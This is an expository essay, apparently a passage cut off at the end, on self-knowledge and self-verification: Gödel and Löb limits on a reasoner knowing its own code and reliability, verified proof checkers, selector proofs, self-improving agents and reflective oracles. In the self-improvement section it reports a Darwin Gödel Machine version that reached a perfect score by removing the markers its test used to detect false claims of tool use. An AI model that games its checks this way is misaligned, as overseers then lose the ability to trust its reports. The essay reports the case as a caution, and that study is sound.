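By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can contain its own complete code. But a reasoner may have the code without recognising it as its own. For example, a robot might find a copy of its own software and work out a great deal about that software without drawing any conclusions about itself. To draw such conclusions, it would also need to know that "what I know is exactly what this program outputs". An ideal reasoner can know this, but only if it does not also know that everything it knows is true.

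### A machine that lists what it knows

Imagine asking a machine to list everything it knows. Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, identifies a machine with such a list, restricted to statements about arithmetic and about the machine's own knowledge. The letter K stands for "I know that", so K(1 + 1 = 2) means "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". Logicians call this combination of arithmetic and knowledge epistemic arithmetic. Alexander assumes that some program can produce the list, and that the machine has five properties:

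- It knows every logical truth.
- If it knows A → B and knows A, it knows B.
- It knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic.
- It knows that it has the three properties above.
- It is factive, meaning that whatever it knows is true.

Many versions add introspection: if the machine knows A, it knows that it knows A.

If a machine lists every statement, it is not factive, because 0 = 1 is on its list. A machine that lists only the theorems of Peano arithmetic is factive, but it does not list the statement that it is factive.

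These are strong idealisations. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner (2018) points out that most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has fundamental particles.

A machine with these properties might also know two further things about itself:

- *Its factivity.* For every statement A, it knows that if it knows A, then A is true.
- *Its code.* There is a particular program e such that, for every statement A, the machine knows that it knows A exactly when e outputs A.

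### Why it cannot know both

A machine that knew both that it knows only truths and that program e outputs exactly what it knows could conclude that e never outputs a falsehood such as 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Alexander also gives a direct proof. It uses a sentence D that amounts to "Program e never outputs this sentence."

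1. Suppose that D is false. Then e outputs D, so the machine knows D, so D is true. This is a contradiction, so D must be true.
2. Step 1 relies only on arithmetic, the machine's code and its factivity. The machine knows all of these, and it knows whatever follows from what it knows, so it knows D.
3. Program e therefore outputs D, which makes D false. But step 1 showed that D is true.

Only step 2 requires the machine to *know* that it is factive. If the machine is factive and knows its code but does not know that it is factive, the argument stops after step 1, and D is a truth that the machine never lists.

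Löb's theorem does not prevent a machine from knowing its own factivity if the machine does not know its code. The proof of the theorem needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. In epistemic arithmetic, K attaches to a statement in the way "not" does. It is not a property of the numbers that encode statements, so the machine cannot form the sentence "I do not know this sentence." Once the machine knows its code, it can form an equivalent sentence, because "program e outputs it" is a property of numbers.

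### Lucas's hidden assumption

This result grew out of a dispute about human minds. Lucas argued that no machine could match him, because he could see that a consistent machine's Gödel sentence was true although the machine could not prove it. But he could see this only if he knew the machine was consistent, which may be very hard to find out. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. This system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, and when Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether it was.

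Gödel had drawn a weaker conclusion in 1951. He allowed that the human mind might be equivalent, in mathematics, to a finite machine that is "unable to completely understand its own functioning". He claimed only that either no machine can match the mind or the mind can never prove certain mathematical truths.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that Lucas's argument tacitly assumes that if Lucas is a machine, he can know which one. Shapiro agrees in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (2006). Benacerraf concluded that he might well be a machine, but one whose program was too complex for him to identify. He also noted that it matters how one identifies the program. A description like "the program on the server in room 12" would not produce the contradiction, because nobody can construct a Gödel sentence from it without reading the code.

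William Reinhardt turned these ideas into theorems in 1985. He distinguished three claims that an ideal reasoner might make true:

- *The weak mechanistic thesis.* Some program outputs exactly what I know.
- *The strong mechanistic thesis.* I know that some program outputs exactly what I know.
- *The super strong mechanistic thesis.* There is a particular program that I know outputs exactly what I know.

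The strong thesis differs from the super strong thesis as knowing that some lottery ticket will win differs from knowing which one will. Reinhardt proved that the super strong thesis contradicts the axioms of epistemic arithmetic, which include the reasoner's knowledge that whatever it knows is true. He also proved that the weak thesis is consistent with these axioms, and conjectured that the strong thesis is too.

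Cheng (2019) explains in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* why a machine that knows it has some code cannot identify that code by searching for it. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every e, whether e outputs exactly what the machine knows. The machine might guess its code correctly, but it could not know that the guess was correct.

### Knowing that one is some machine

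Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). A machine can therefore know that everything it knows is true and that it is some program, as long as it does not know which one.

Alexander gives a simpler example of a machine that knows it is factive. Its axioms are the five properties above and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and it knows exactly what follows from them. Factivity is one of the axioms, so the machine knows it. A program can list everything that follows from the axioms, so the machine has a code, but the axioms do not mention that code.

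Alexander must still show that the axioms are true of this machine. The argument could be circular, because the factivity axiom implies that everything that follows from the axioms is true, including the factivity axiom itself. He avoids this by first counting a statement as known only if it both follows from the axioms and is true. Whether KA is true then depends only on A, which is simpler, so he can settle which statements are true in order of complexity. All the axioms are true under this definition, and so is everything that follows from them, so requiring known statements to be true excludes nothing.

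Carlson's machine also knows that it has a code, and his proof is much more elaborate. He divided the machine's knowledge into stages, so that what it knows about itself at one stage concerns only earlier stages. He numbered the stages with ordinals, which continue the whole numbers beyond infinity, and showed that from certain stages onwards the machine learns nothing new about the earlier ones. This let him remove the stage numbers. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander, 2018) uses far fewer ordinals and more elementary methods, but proves a weaker result, in which the machine need not have introspection and knows less about its own ability to draw conclusions.

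### A machine that knows its own code

The alternative is for the machine to know its code but not its factivity. Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs such a machine as follows:

1. For any program e, write a list of axioms. It includes logic, arithmetic, introspection and, for every A, "I know A exactly when program e outputs A." It also includes the statement that the machine knows each of these axioms. It does not include factivity.
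2. For any e, a program can work out everything that follows from this list.
3. By the recursion theorem, some program e obtains its own code, writes the list of axioms for that code, and outputs everything that follows from them.
4. Let the machine know exactly what this program outputs.

The axiom about program e is true because step 4 makes it true, and the machine knows it because it is on the list of axioms. One can check that the other axioms are also true. Everything that follows from the axioms is therefore true, so the machine is factive. This time the argument is not circular, because factivity is not one of the axioms.

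Anyone outside the machine can follow this proof, but by Löb's theorem the machine cannot know its conclusion.

The dichotomy means that an ideal reasoner can know its own mechanism exactly or have a guarantee of its own reliability, but not both. The reasoner without the guarantee may be just as reliable. Carlson's and Alexander's machines are both factive, so neither is wrong about itself. Designers who want a machine to know its own code can still prove from outside the machine that it is factive.

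Knowing the code is also safer if the reasoner can form sentences such as "I do not know this sentence." Knowing one's own factivity then leads to a contradiction even without knowing one's code, as it does in S5. This is called the Knower paradox, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz cites it against arguments like Lucas's. He says they naively assume that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander 2012) shows that such sentences cause no contradiction if the reasoner is factive but does not have to know that it is. Koellner instead avoids the contradiction by changing the theory of truth.

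### Machines that know one another

Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, extends both solutions to infinitely many machines. Suppose that some machines rank below others, and that no sequence of machines goes down the ranking for ever. Numbering the machines 0, 1, 2 and so on, with lower numbers below higher ones, gives such a ranking. The machines can then all be factive in either of two arrangements:

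- Every machine knows the code of every machine, including its own, and knows that the machines below it are factive.
- Every machine knows the codes of the machines below it, knows that they and it are factive, and knows that every machine has some code.

For the first arrangement, Alexander proves that the machines are factive by working from the bottom of the ranking upwards.

Suppose the numbered machines are successive versions of one reasoner. In the second arrangement, each version knows the exact code of every earlier version and knows that it and they are factive, but it doesn't know its own current code.

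If two machines, A and B, each know both their codes, they cannot each know that the other is factive. If they did, A could run B's code and find out that B knows "if A knows S, then S is true", for any statement S. Since A knows that B is factive, A would conclude that this is true. A would then know both its own factivity and its own code, which is impossible.

The ranking also matters for agents that build their own successors. If each agent knows that all its successors are factive, they rank below it, so an endless line of successors goes down the ranking forever. Alexander proves that neither arrangement is possible with such a ranking if the machines can express statements about ordinals that a program can describe and know basic facts about those ordinals. Without this requirement, some rankings that go down forever allow both arrangements, but his proof does not construct one.

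### Reasoners that make mistakes

The dichotomy applies to reasoners that believe nothing false. A fallible reasoner can believe both that it is program e and that it is never wrong. But if it really is program e and draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, it will contradict itself. By steps 1 and 2 of the proof, it believes D, so e outputs D. A calculation confirms this, so the reasoner also believes that D is false. It can avoid this contradiction by admitting that some of its beliefs may be false. It can still know its code and that, say, 9,990 of its last 10,000 answers were right.

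Limited time and memory would do little to stop a program from deriving D, because the argument for D is only a few lines long. But a real program does not have to output everything that follows from the information it has. Its programmers could block it from outputting D, and D would then be true.

People also don't draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe. Alexander would like to say that the four-colour theorem is true, because he trusts the published proof, and that he does not know it, because he is confident that he will never find a proof himself. These statements are inconsistent for an ideal reasoner, which knows everything that follows from its axioms. But he believes he could accept both for his whole life without stating a contradiction.

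Shapiro notes that Benacerraf's point rules out only a proof by a reasoner that it is a particular machine, and that the reasoner might still have "very good inductive evidence" that it is.

Suppose a reasoner outputs whatever it is at least 99% sure of. It is 99% sure that it is program e, and 99% sure that D is true if it outputs D. Since D follows from these two beliefs and some arithmetic, the reasoner should be at least 98% sure of D. Its confidence in D may still be below 99%, so it need not output D, and no contradiction follows. If it were 99.9% sure of each belief, it would have to be at least 99.8% sure of D, so it would output D, and D would be false.

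## How far can real systems verify themselves?

Proof checkers are the closest real counterparts of a machine that lists only truths. They are programs that read a formal proof and report whether every step follows the rules of some logic. In *Metamath Zero*, Carneiro (2019) distinguishes two ways a proof checker can fail. Its logic may be unsound, so that someone can prove a falsehood while following the rules exactly, or its code may have a bug that makes it accept steps the rules forbid.

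Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent checker from proving that its logic is consistent, but not from proving that its own code follows that logic. That the code follows the logic is a fact about one particular program, like the fact that a chess program makes only legal moves.

Carneiro worries much more about bugs than about logic. Logicians have studied Peano arithmetic and ZFC for about a century, whereas a checker is ordinary software that relies on a compiler, an operating system and a chip. A typical bug concerns the names of variables. The statement "some number y is greater than x" is true for every number x. If a program simply replaces x with y, it gets "some number y is greater than y", which is false, so it has to rename one of the variables first. Harrison reports in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) that some versions of the HOL family of provers failed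 to do this. At least once, people announced that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, but the supposed proof depended on a bug.

### Two proofs about HOL Light

In HOL Light, a member of this family, only a kernel of about 400 lines can create theorems. A bug elsewhere in the program may stop a user from finding a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem. Harrison translated the kernel's main functions into definitions in HOL Light's own logic, then used HOL Light to reason about them. HOL Light could not prove its own logic consistent, so he proved two similar results.

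The logic deals with truth values, "individuals", and functions built up from these. Its axiom of infinity implies that there are infinitely many individuals. Harrison first shows that ordinary HOL Light proves that the logic is consistent if this axiom is removed. A universe with two truth values and one individual is then enough to model the logic. It has four functions from truth values to truth values, and only finitely many functions of any other type. The remaining axioms are true in this universe, and the rules derive only true statements from true ones, so no proof can end in a contradiction.

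The second result covers the full logic, but HOL Light needs an extra axiom to prove it. The universe must now contain an infinite set, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on. HOL Light can't prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all, so Harrison added an axiom that one exists. ZFC proves this axiom, so most mathematicians would accept it. But adding it makes the system used for the proof stronger than the one being verified.

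The first result is useful even though people who use HOL Light want the axiom of infinity. According to Harrison, almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had to do with renaming variables, and such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom. A consistency proof for the logic without the axiom therefore covers most of what people worry about.

Harrison's model of the kernel did not include the rules for defining new constants and types, and it only imitated some features of the programming language, such as exceptions. He also assumed that the compiler and hardware work. A bug in HOL Light might have let it "prove" its own correctness, but he thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed would first appear in this proof. Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but a very different design, can also recheck HOL Light's proofs, and it probably doesn't have the same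 bugs.

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues filled some of these gaps in 2014. They proved that the logic, including its rules for definitions, is sound. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that this kernel follows the logic. Candle, a later prover based on this work, extends the guarantee to the machine code. These soundness theorems assume that a large enough universe of sets exists. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) reduced this assumption to a standard one about very large infinite sets. By Gödel's theorem, nobody can remove it without using a stronger system.

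In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) used Isabelle/HOL to study a core version of the same logic and found exactly where the extra assumption becomes necessary. The sentences "there is at least one individual", "there are at least two individuals", and so on are all true only in an infinite universe. Yet Isabelle/HOL proves, without extra axioms, that adding them all to the logic causes no contradiction. Any proof uses only finitely many of the sentences, and a large enough finite universe makes those true.

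The axiom of infinity is a single sentence stating that some function sends different individuals to different individuals but misses at least one individual, as "add 1" misses 0. No finite universe has such a function, so the argument fails, and Isabelle/HOL needs an axiom like Harrison's. The axiom of infinity implies every sentence on the list, but Benzmüller and Kirchner prove that the list doesn't imply the axiom. Their model has infinitely many individuals but too few functions to include one of the required kind.

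A computer has checked all their theorems, but their claim that no other method could avoid the extra axiom rests on Gödel's theorem and an argument on paper. Their results concern only the logic and don't verify any prover's code.

### A chain of checkers

Jared Davis's doctoral thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, presents Milawa, a prover made up of eleven proof checkers. Level 1 accepts only the most basic proof steps and is simple enough that people can convince themselves it is sound by reading it. Each further level accepts new kinds of steps, which make proofs shorter. Level 11 is like a simplified version of ACL2, an established prover.

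Davis proved for each level that if it accepts a proof of a statement, the statement also has a Level 1 proof. He used Level 11 to find these proofs about the levels, without trusting it. He then translated them so that Level 1 could check the proof about Level 2, Level 2 could check the proof about Level 3, and so on. Anyone who trusts Level 1 can therefore trust Level 11.

Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because Milawa proves only that Level 11 accepts nothing that Level 1 couldn't prove, not that Level 1's theorems are true. The power station's controller could likewise prove that its faster copy uses the same proof system T, but it had to reject the copy because it couldn't prove that T's theorems are true.

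Lean, a prover that many mathematicians use, shows how much work such a project takes for a larger system. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3. Lean 4 is almost a complete rewrite, and developers introduced some soundness bugs into its kernel while adding features to make it faster. In response, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second checker for Lean 4, written in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and takes 20–50% longer than the original checker.

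Because the new checker is written in Lean, people can also use Lean to prove that it works correctly, but Carneiro had taken only the first steps towards this. The proof relies on each expression in Lean having essentially one type. He had published a proof of this earlier but found an error in it, so the claim became a conjecture again. The error doesn't affect his proof that Lean is consistent if ZFC with some additional axioms is. However, that proof doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, because some of Lean 4's new features change the theory.

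In *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), Lawrence Paulson, who created the Isabelle proof assistant, describes the first computer-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem, which exposed gaps and errors in the published versions. But in an *FOM comment*, posted to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he called it "perverse" to trust proof assistants to verify themselves, and asked for proofs that people can read. In a discussion with Makarius, another Isabelle developer, he noted that an extreme sceptic would see a fully verified prover as just thousands more lines of code. In a thread started by Schmalz, he wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had often seen unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties do so.

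### Does arithmetic prove its own consistency?

These projects all accept that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own. He doesn't dispute Gödel's theorem but thinks it concerns the wrong statement.

Consistency means that no derivation ends in 0 = 1. Artemov treats this as an infinite series of claims, one for each derivation, that it doesn't end in 0 = 1. Gödel's theorem is about a single formula, which states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in some structures that contain infinitely large "numbers" besides the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, one of the infinitely large numbers counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no real proof. The formula is false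 there, while every claim in the series is still true. Artemov concludes that the formula is stronger than consistency.

To prove a series of claims F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, he uses a *selector proof*, which has two parts:

- The *selector* is a program s that takes a number n and writes out a proof of Fₙ.
- The *verifier* is one ordinary proof that, for every n, s(n) is a proof of Fₙ.

Textbooks use this method without naming it. For example, the law that X implies not-not-X holds for every formula X. Arithmetic can't express this as a single statement about all formulas, so logicians show how to prove it for any given formula.

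The computer scientist Moshe Vardi suggested a case in which a selector proof of consistency is very simple. The construction starts with Peano arithmetic, adds an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adds an axiom that the resulting system is consistent, and so on forever. S is the system with all these axioms. Any derivation in S uses only finitely many of them, so it belongs to some stage of the construction. By the next axiom, that stage is consistent, so the derivation doesn't end in 0 = 1. S can prove that this method works for all its derivations, but by Gödel's theorem it can't prove the single formula stating that S is consistent.

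For Peano arithmetic itself, the selector first finds a number n such that the derivation uses only the first n axioms. Peano arithmetic can prove those axioms consistent using a definition of truth for formulas up to a certain complexity. No single definition of truth within arithmetic covers all formulas, so each derivation needs its own definition.

One objection is that Peano arithmetic would prove all this even if it were inconsistent. Artemov (2026) replies in *Provability of Consistency* that we should be convinced by the informal mathematical argument, which would fail if the system were inconsistent. Formalising that argument shows that it uses no assumptions from outside Peano arithmetic.

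But the reasoning in Weaver's counterexample about provable instances shows that a much simpler selector also meets the definition. It checks whether the given derivation ends in 0 = 1. If the derivation does, the system is inconsistent and therefore proves everything. This selector gives us no reason to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the existence of a selector proof is not evidence of consistency.

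Gadsby (2025) shows in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that a system T has a selector proof that a system W is consistent if and only if T can prove "if T is consistent, W is consistent". Aleksandar Ignjatović had noted this earlier. The condition holds trivially when W is T, but no sound T can meet it when W is T together with the axiom that T is consistent. Kurahashi and Sinclaire had independently noticed this limit for Peano arithmetic.

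Gadsby doesn't take a position on whether the series or the formula is the better definition of consistency. Artemov makes a reasonable case that the series is closer to what David Hilbert, who first called for consistency proofs, had in mind. His claim that his results remove "perceived logical barriers" to self-verifying AI is harder to accept. A selector proof adds no theorems to Peano arithmetic. It gives a separate proof of each claim, but to approve its successor, the agent needs a general statement about all the successor's proofs.

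Another way to avoid Gödel's theorem is to rule out only contradictions with proofs up to a given length. A consistent system T can always prove that no proof of 0 = 1 has at most n symbols, by checking every string up to that length. With 50 different symbols, there are about 50ⁿ strings to check. In the 1980s, Pavel Pudlák showed that standard systems have far shorter proofs of this fact, with length at most polynomial in n. The length must still grow at least as fast as some fixed positive power of n. T can therefore rule out short contradictions with proofs of reasonable length, but no single proof in T rules out all contradictions.

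### Programs that improve themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It searches for such proofs while it does its ordinary work. It can rewrite any part of its code, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that rewriting now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Since continuing could lead to a better rewrite later, the proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for one.

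This guarantee depends on the machine's axioms about itself and its environment, and the machine misses every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say the main practical difficulty is obtaining an adequate model and a proof for changes to complex learning systems. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers of practical systems have given up on such proofs, so there are no measured results to compare with the guarantee.

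In a July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem to build a program that simulates itself, then extend the construction to programs that also rewrite their own code. They prove that these programs are equivalent, in a certain sense, to Gödel machines, and so have the same guarantee of optimality. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement. The studies they review suggest that when language models criticise and revise their own answers, the answers stop improving after a few rounds, and that without outside feedback the revisions often make them worse.

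The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces proofs with tests. A language model edits the code of a programming agent, and the system tests each new version on a benchmark and stores the working versions as starting points for further edits. The agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another benchmark, Polyglot.

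These are large gains, but they come with no guarantee, and a higher score doesn't always mean a better program. In one experiment, the system tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims.

Even if a program doesn't tamper with the test, it may score well by luck, and a system that tries many changes will adopt some that were only lucky. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a system that repeatedly adjusted a numerical method. When the system adopted every change that did better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of the runs included at least one adopted change that was not an improvement.

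Their statistical Gödel machine limits this risk. The designers choose δ, the highest acceptable probability of *ever* adopting a change that isn't an improvement. The system then tests each promising change on new data, and the k-th test may wrongly approve a change with probability at most

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

If δ is 5%, the first test has an error probability of at most 2.5%, the second about 0.83%, and the third about 0.42%. However many tests the system runs, these probabilities never add up to more than 5%. So there is at least a 95% chance that every change the system adopts is a real improvement on the chosen measure, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will find any improvements.

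The tests can require many comparisons between the old and new versions. Suppose a change would raise the success rate by two percentage points, and the designers want a 90% chance of adopting it. Under one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 59,000 comparisons are enough if this is the first test, and about 92,000 if it is the tenth. Other kinds of tests may need fewer. A real learning system adopted a change in only one of their demonstrations. That system, an image classifier, attempted two changes, adopting the first and rejecting the second.

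*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that accepts occasional mistakes in return for more improvements. It limits the expected share of adopted changes that make performance worse by at least a chosen amount. TRUST was tested with two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. When the system adopted every change with a higher score, an average of 45.59% of the adopted changes were not actual improvements, compared with 2.78% under TRUST. TRUST also raised final scores by an average of 24.84 percentage points, more than any other method in the comparison. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing test questions can inflate the scores.

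In Wu and colleagues' design, the self-improving program must not be able to alter the tests, the test data or the record of how much of δ it has used. Changing any of these needs a separate justification. A fixed part of the system tests the rest by a measure that people have chosen, so the program doesn't verify itself.

### Checking the answers instead

People can also rely on an unverified reasoner if they check each of its answers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).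 The checkers used only the finished proof, so no one had to show that Claude's reasoning is sound in general.

Löb's theorem allows this kind of trust because it applies only when the proof is not specified, as in "if there is *some* proof of A, then A". For any particular proof p and statement A, Peano arithmetic can prove "if p is a proof of A, then A". If p is a proof of A, then Peano arithmetic proves A, and if it isn't, a calculation shows that. The implication follows in both cases. Gödel suggested this in 1938.

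*Metamath Zero* shows how little the reader of a checked proof has to trust. It puts the statement of the theorem in one file and the proof in another, and the verifier treats the proof file as if an adversary had written it. People still have to trust the verifier and the computer it runs on, and they have to read the statement to check that it means what they think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, reading the statement is far less work than reading 17 million lines. Carneiro's verifier is also fast, checking a library of more than 34,000 proofs in about a fifth of a second.

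Anyone who relies on a Lean proof also has to trust Lean's logic. Even a consistent logic can prove falsehoods. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it remains so when the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is added. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) therefore goes beyond consistency and shows that Lean's logic proves exactly the same statements of arithmetic as ZFC with an axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number. The same is true of statements about sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of arithmetic, so anyone who accepts those axioms has good reason to accept a Lean proof of it. The theorem is about Lean's rules, so the code could still have a bug, but independent checkers make it less likely that one would go unnoticed.

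This approach works only for answers that come with something to check, and one correct proof doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. An agent that approves a successor also approves all the successor's later decisions, most of which nobody has seen yet. But the power station's engineers could leave the old proof checker between the new controller and the pumps. The old checker would then examine every proof before the new controller could act on it, however fast the controller searched for proofs.

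## Do probabilities remove the contradiction?

A counterpredictive program defeats a yes/no predictor by reversing its answer. Reversal may no longer work if the prediction is a probability. Suppose a program reads a forecast p of the chance that it will answer "yes", and then answers "yes" with probability 1 − p. A forecast of 50% is correct, because reversing it also gives 50%.

### Forecasts that survive publication

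Lawvere's general form of the diagonal argument needs an operation that changes every output, as NOT changes both "yes" and "no". No continuous function f from the numbers between 0 and 1, inclusive, to that same range can change every number. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x is 0 and at most 0 when x is 1. Because this difference is also continuous, it must equal 0 somewhere in that range, which gives a fixed point, where f(x) = x. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several numbers at once.

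In 1954, Herbert Simon applied this theorem to election forecasts, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani applied it to price forecasts. They were responding to the worry that a published forecast must turn out false if people react to it. If the outcome depends continuously on the published number, at least one number will come true if published.

For example, suppose that 60% of voters would choose a candidate if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe, so she loses a quarter of a percentage point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A published forecast of 60% would be wrong, because she would get 57.5%. Publishing 57.5% would also be wrong, because she would then get about 58.1%. But a forecast of 58% would be correct, because she would lose two points and get 58%.

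The pollster can find this number only by knowing how voters react, and the theorem doesn't supply that knowledge. The forecast may also be less informative than people want. Suppose voters always turn against whichever of two candidates they expect to win. Then no announcement of a winner can come true. If the reaction is continuous, a forecast of the vote share can come true, but only if it is an exact tie.

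Without continuity, the contradiction returns. Suppose someone turns left if the forecast chance of turning left is below 50%, and turns right otherwise. Any forecast below 50% should have been 100%, and any other forecast should have been 0%. This person can defeat any predictor by distinguishing 49.999% from 50%, so a theory of self-prediction with probabilities has to stop programs from reacting so sharply. Reflective oracles do this by answering at random when a probability is exactly at the threshold. Logical inductors do it by considering only bettors whose bets vary continuously with the probabilities.

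### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they could not compute. An oracle for the halting problem doesn't make complete self-prediction possible, because it can answer questions about ordinary programs but not, in general, about programs that consult it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle.

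A question to the oracle O consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and call O, but it must halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, and O follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, O answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any odds.

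Each call is independent of the others, even if the question is the same.

Now let L be a program that obtains its own code, queries O on whether L will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and outputs the opposite of the result. If O returns 1 with probability q, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. Suppose that 1 − q is greater than ½. O must then always answer 1, so q is 1 and 1 − q is 0, which is a contradiction.
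2. Suppose that 1 − q is less than ½. O must then always answer 0, so q is 0 and 1 − q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. The only remaining possibility is that 1 − q is exactly ½. O answers by tossing a fair coin, L outputs 1 half the time, and O has followed its rules.

If L's query used a threshold of 0.8 instead, then by the same reasoning O would return 1 in 20% of calls, so L would output 1 in 80% of runs.

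O correctly predicts only how often L outputs 1. In every run, L outputs the opposite of the answer it receives, so random forecasts still do not help in the quantum experiment of Wani and colleagues.

A program that repeats the oracle's answer, instead of reversing it, has too many solutions. O can always answer 0, always answer 1 or toss a fair coin, and each choice is correct because the program copies it. The rules therefore allow many different reflective oracles, and what such programs do depends partly on which one is used.

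### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is a reflective oracle for all questions at once. They also give a simpler proof, based on game theory, for a finite list of questions. Suppose that the programs on the list ask only questions on the list, and that each makes at most B calls. Let xᵢ be the chance that O answers 1 to question i, which concerns program Mᵢ and threshold pᵢ. The chance that Mᵢ outputs 1 is the sum of the chances of all the combinations of answers that lead it to do so, and this sum varies continuously with the xᵢ.

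We can define a game with one player for each question. Player i chooses 0 or 1, and receives pᵢ for choosing 0. For choosing 1, the player's average payoff is the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1. John Nash proved, using a fixed-point theorem, that every finite game has an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In equilibrium, player i chooses 1 if Mᵢ's probability of outputting 1 is greater than pᵢ, chooses 0 if it is less, and randomises only if the two are equal. These are the rules for O, so the players' equilibrium strategies provide the oracle's answers.

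The actual game needs more players, because a program may include a question about itself or repeat the same question several times. Some extra players imitate the original ones to provide independent copies of their answers, and others bet against the imitators to keep them accurate. For n questions the game has n(2B + 1) players, so the game for the program L has three.

The connection also works in the other direction. Agents that use the oracle to choose their actions end up in a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Like Wolpert's two devices, two ordinary programs can't both predict each other correctly in this game. With a reflective oracle, each can find its best choice against the other's probabilities, and both choose heads half the time.

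To choose between two actions, an agent queries O about a coin that comes up 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the actions' expected values, each between 0 and 1. If u₁ is 0.75 and u₀ is 0.65, the probability is 0.55. This is more than ½, so O returns 1 and the agent takes the better action. The calculation treats the other player as an ordinary part of the environment.

### What the oracle costs

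No ordinary program can replace a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 0.1, the chance that O answers 1 to any question. A counterpredictive program D could then calculate this chance for the question of whether D outputs 1 with a probability greater than ½. D would output 0 if the result is above ½ and 1 otherwise. D uses no randomness, so O's answer is certain to match D's output, and the calculated chance would be wrong by at least ½.

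Some reflective oracles, however, are limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) establishes this for all its constructions. Limit computable means that a program can produce an endless series of approximations that approach the correct value, but there is no general way to tell how close the current one is. The halting problem is also limit computable. A program can answer that another program will run for ever, then change its answer if that program stops. The answer is eventually right, but there is no general way to tell whether it will still change. Reflective oracles therefore show that accurate probabilistic self-prediction involves no contradiction, but they don't provide a way to build a machine that does it.

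### An agent that plans by predicting itself

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that considers a vast range of possible environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward. To find that action, it searches through all possible sequences of its future actions. With just two choices at each step, there are more than a million sequences of 20 actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which replaces this search with a prediction of its own behaviour.

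As Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) explain in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Self-AIXI considers many policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and gives each a weight. After every action, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of the policies that predicted the action well. It then values each possible next action by the reward it would expect if it took that action now and behaved afterwards as the weighted policies predict. In symbols, the value of action a is

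Σ ω(π) · w(ν) · Q(a, π, ν),

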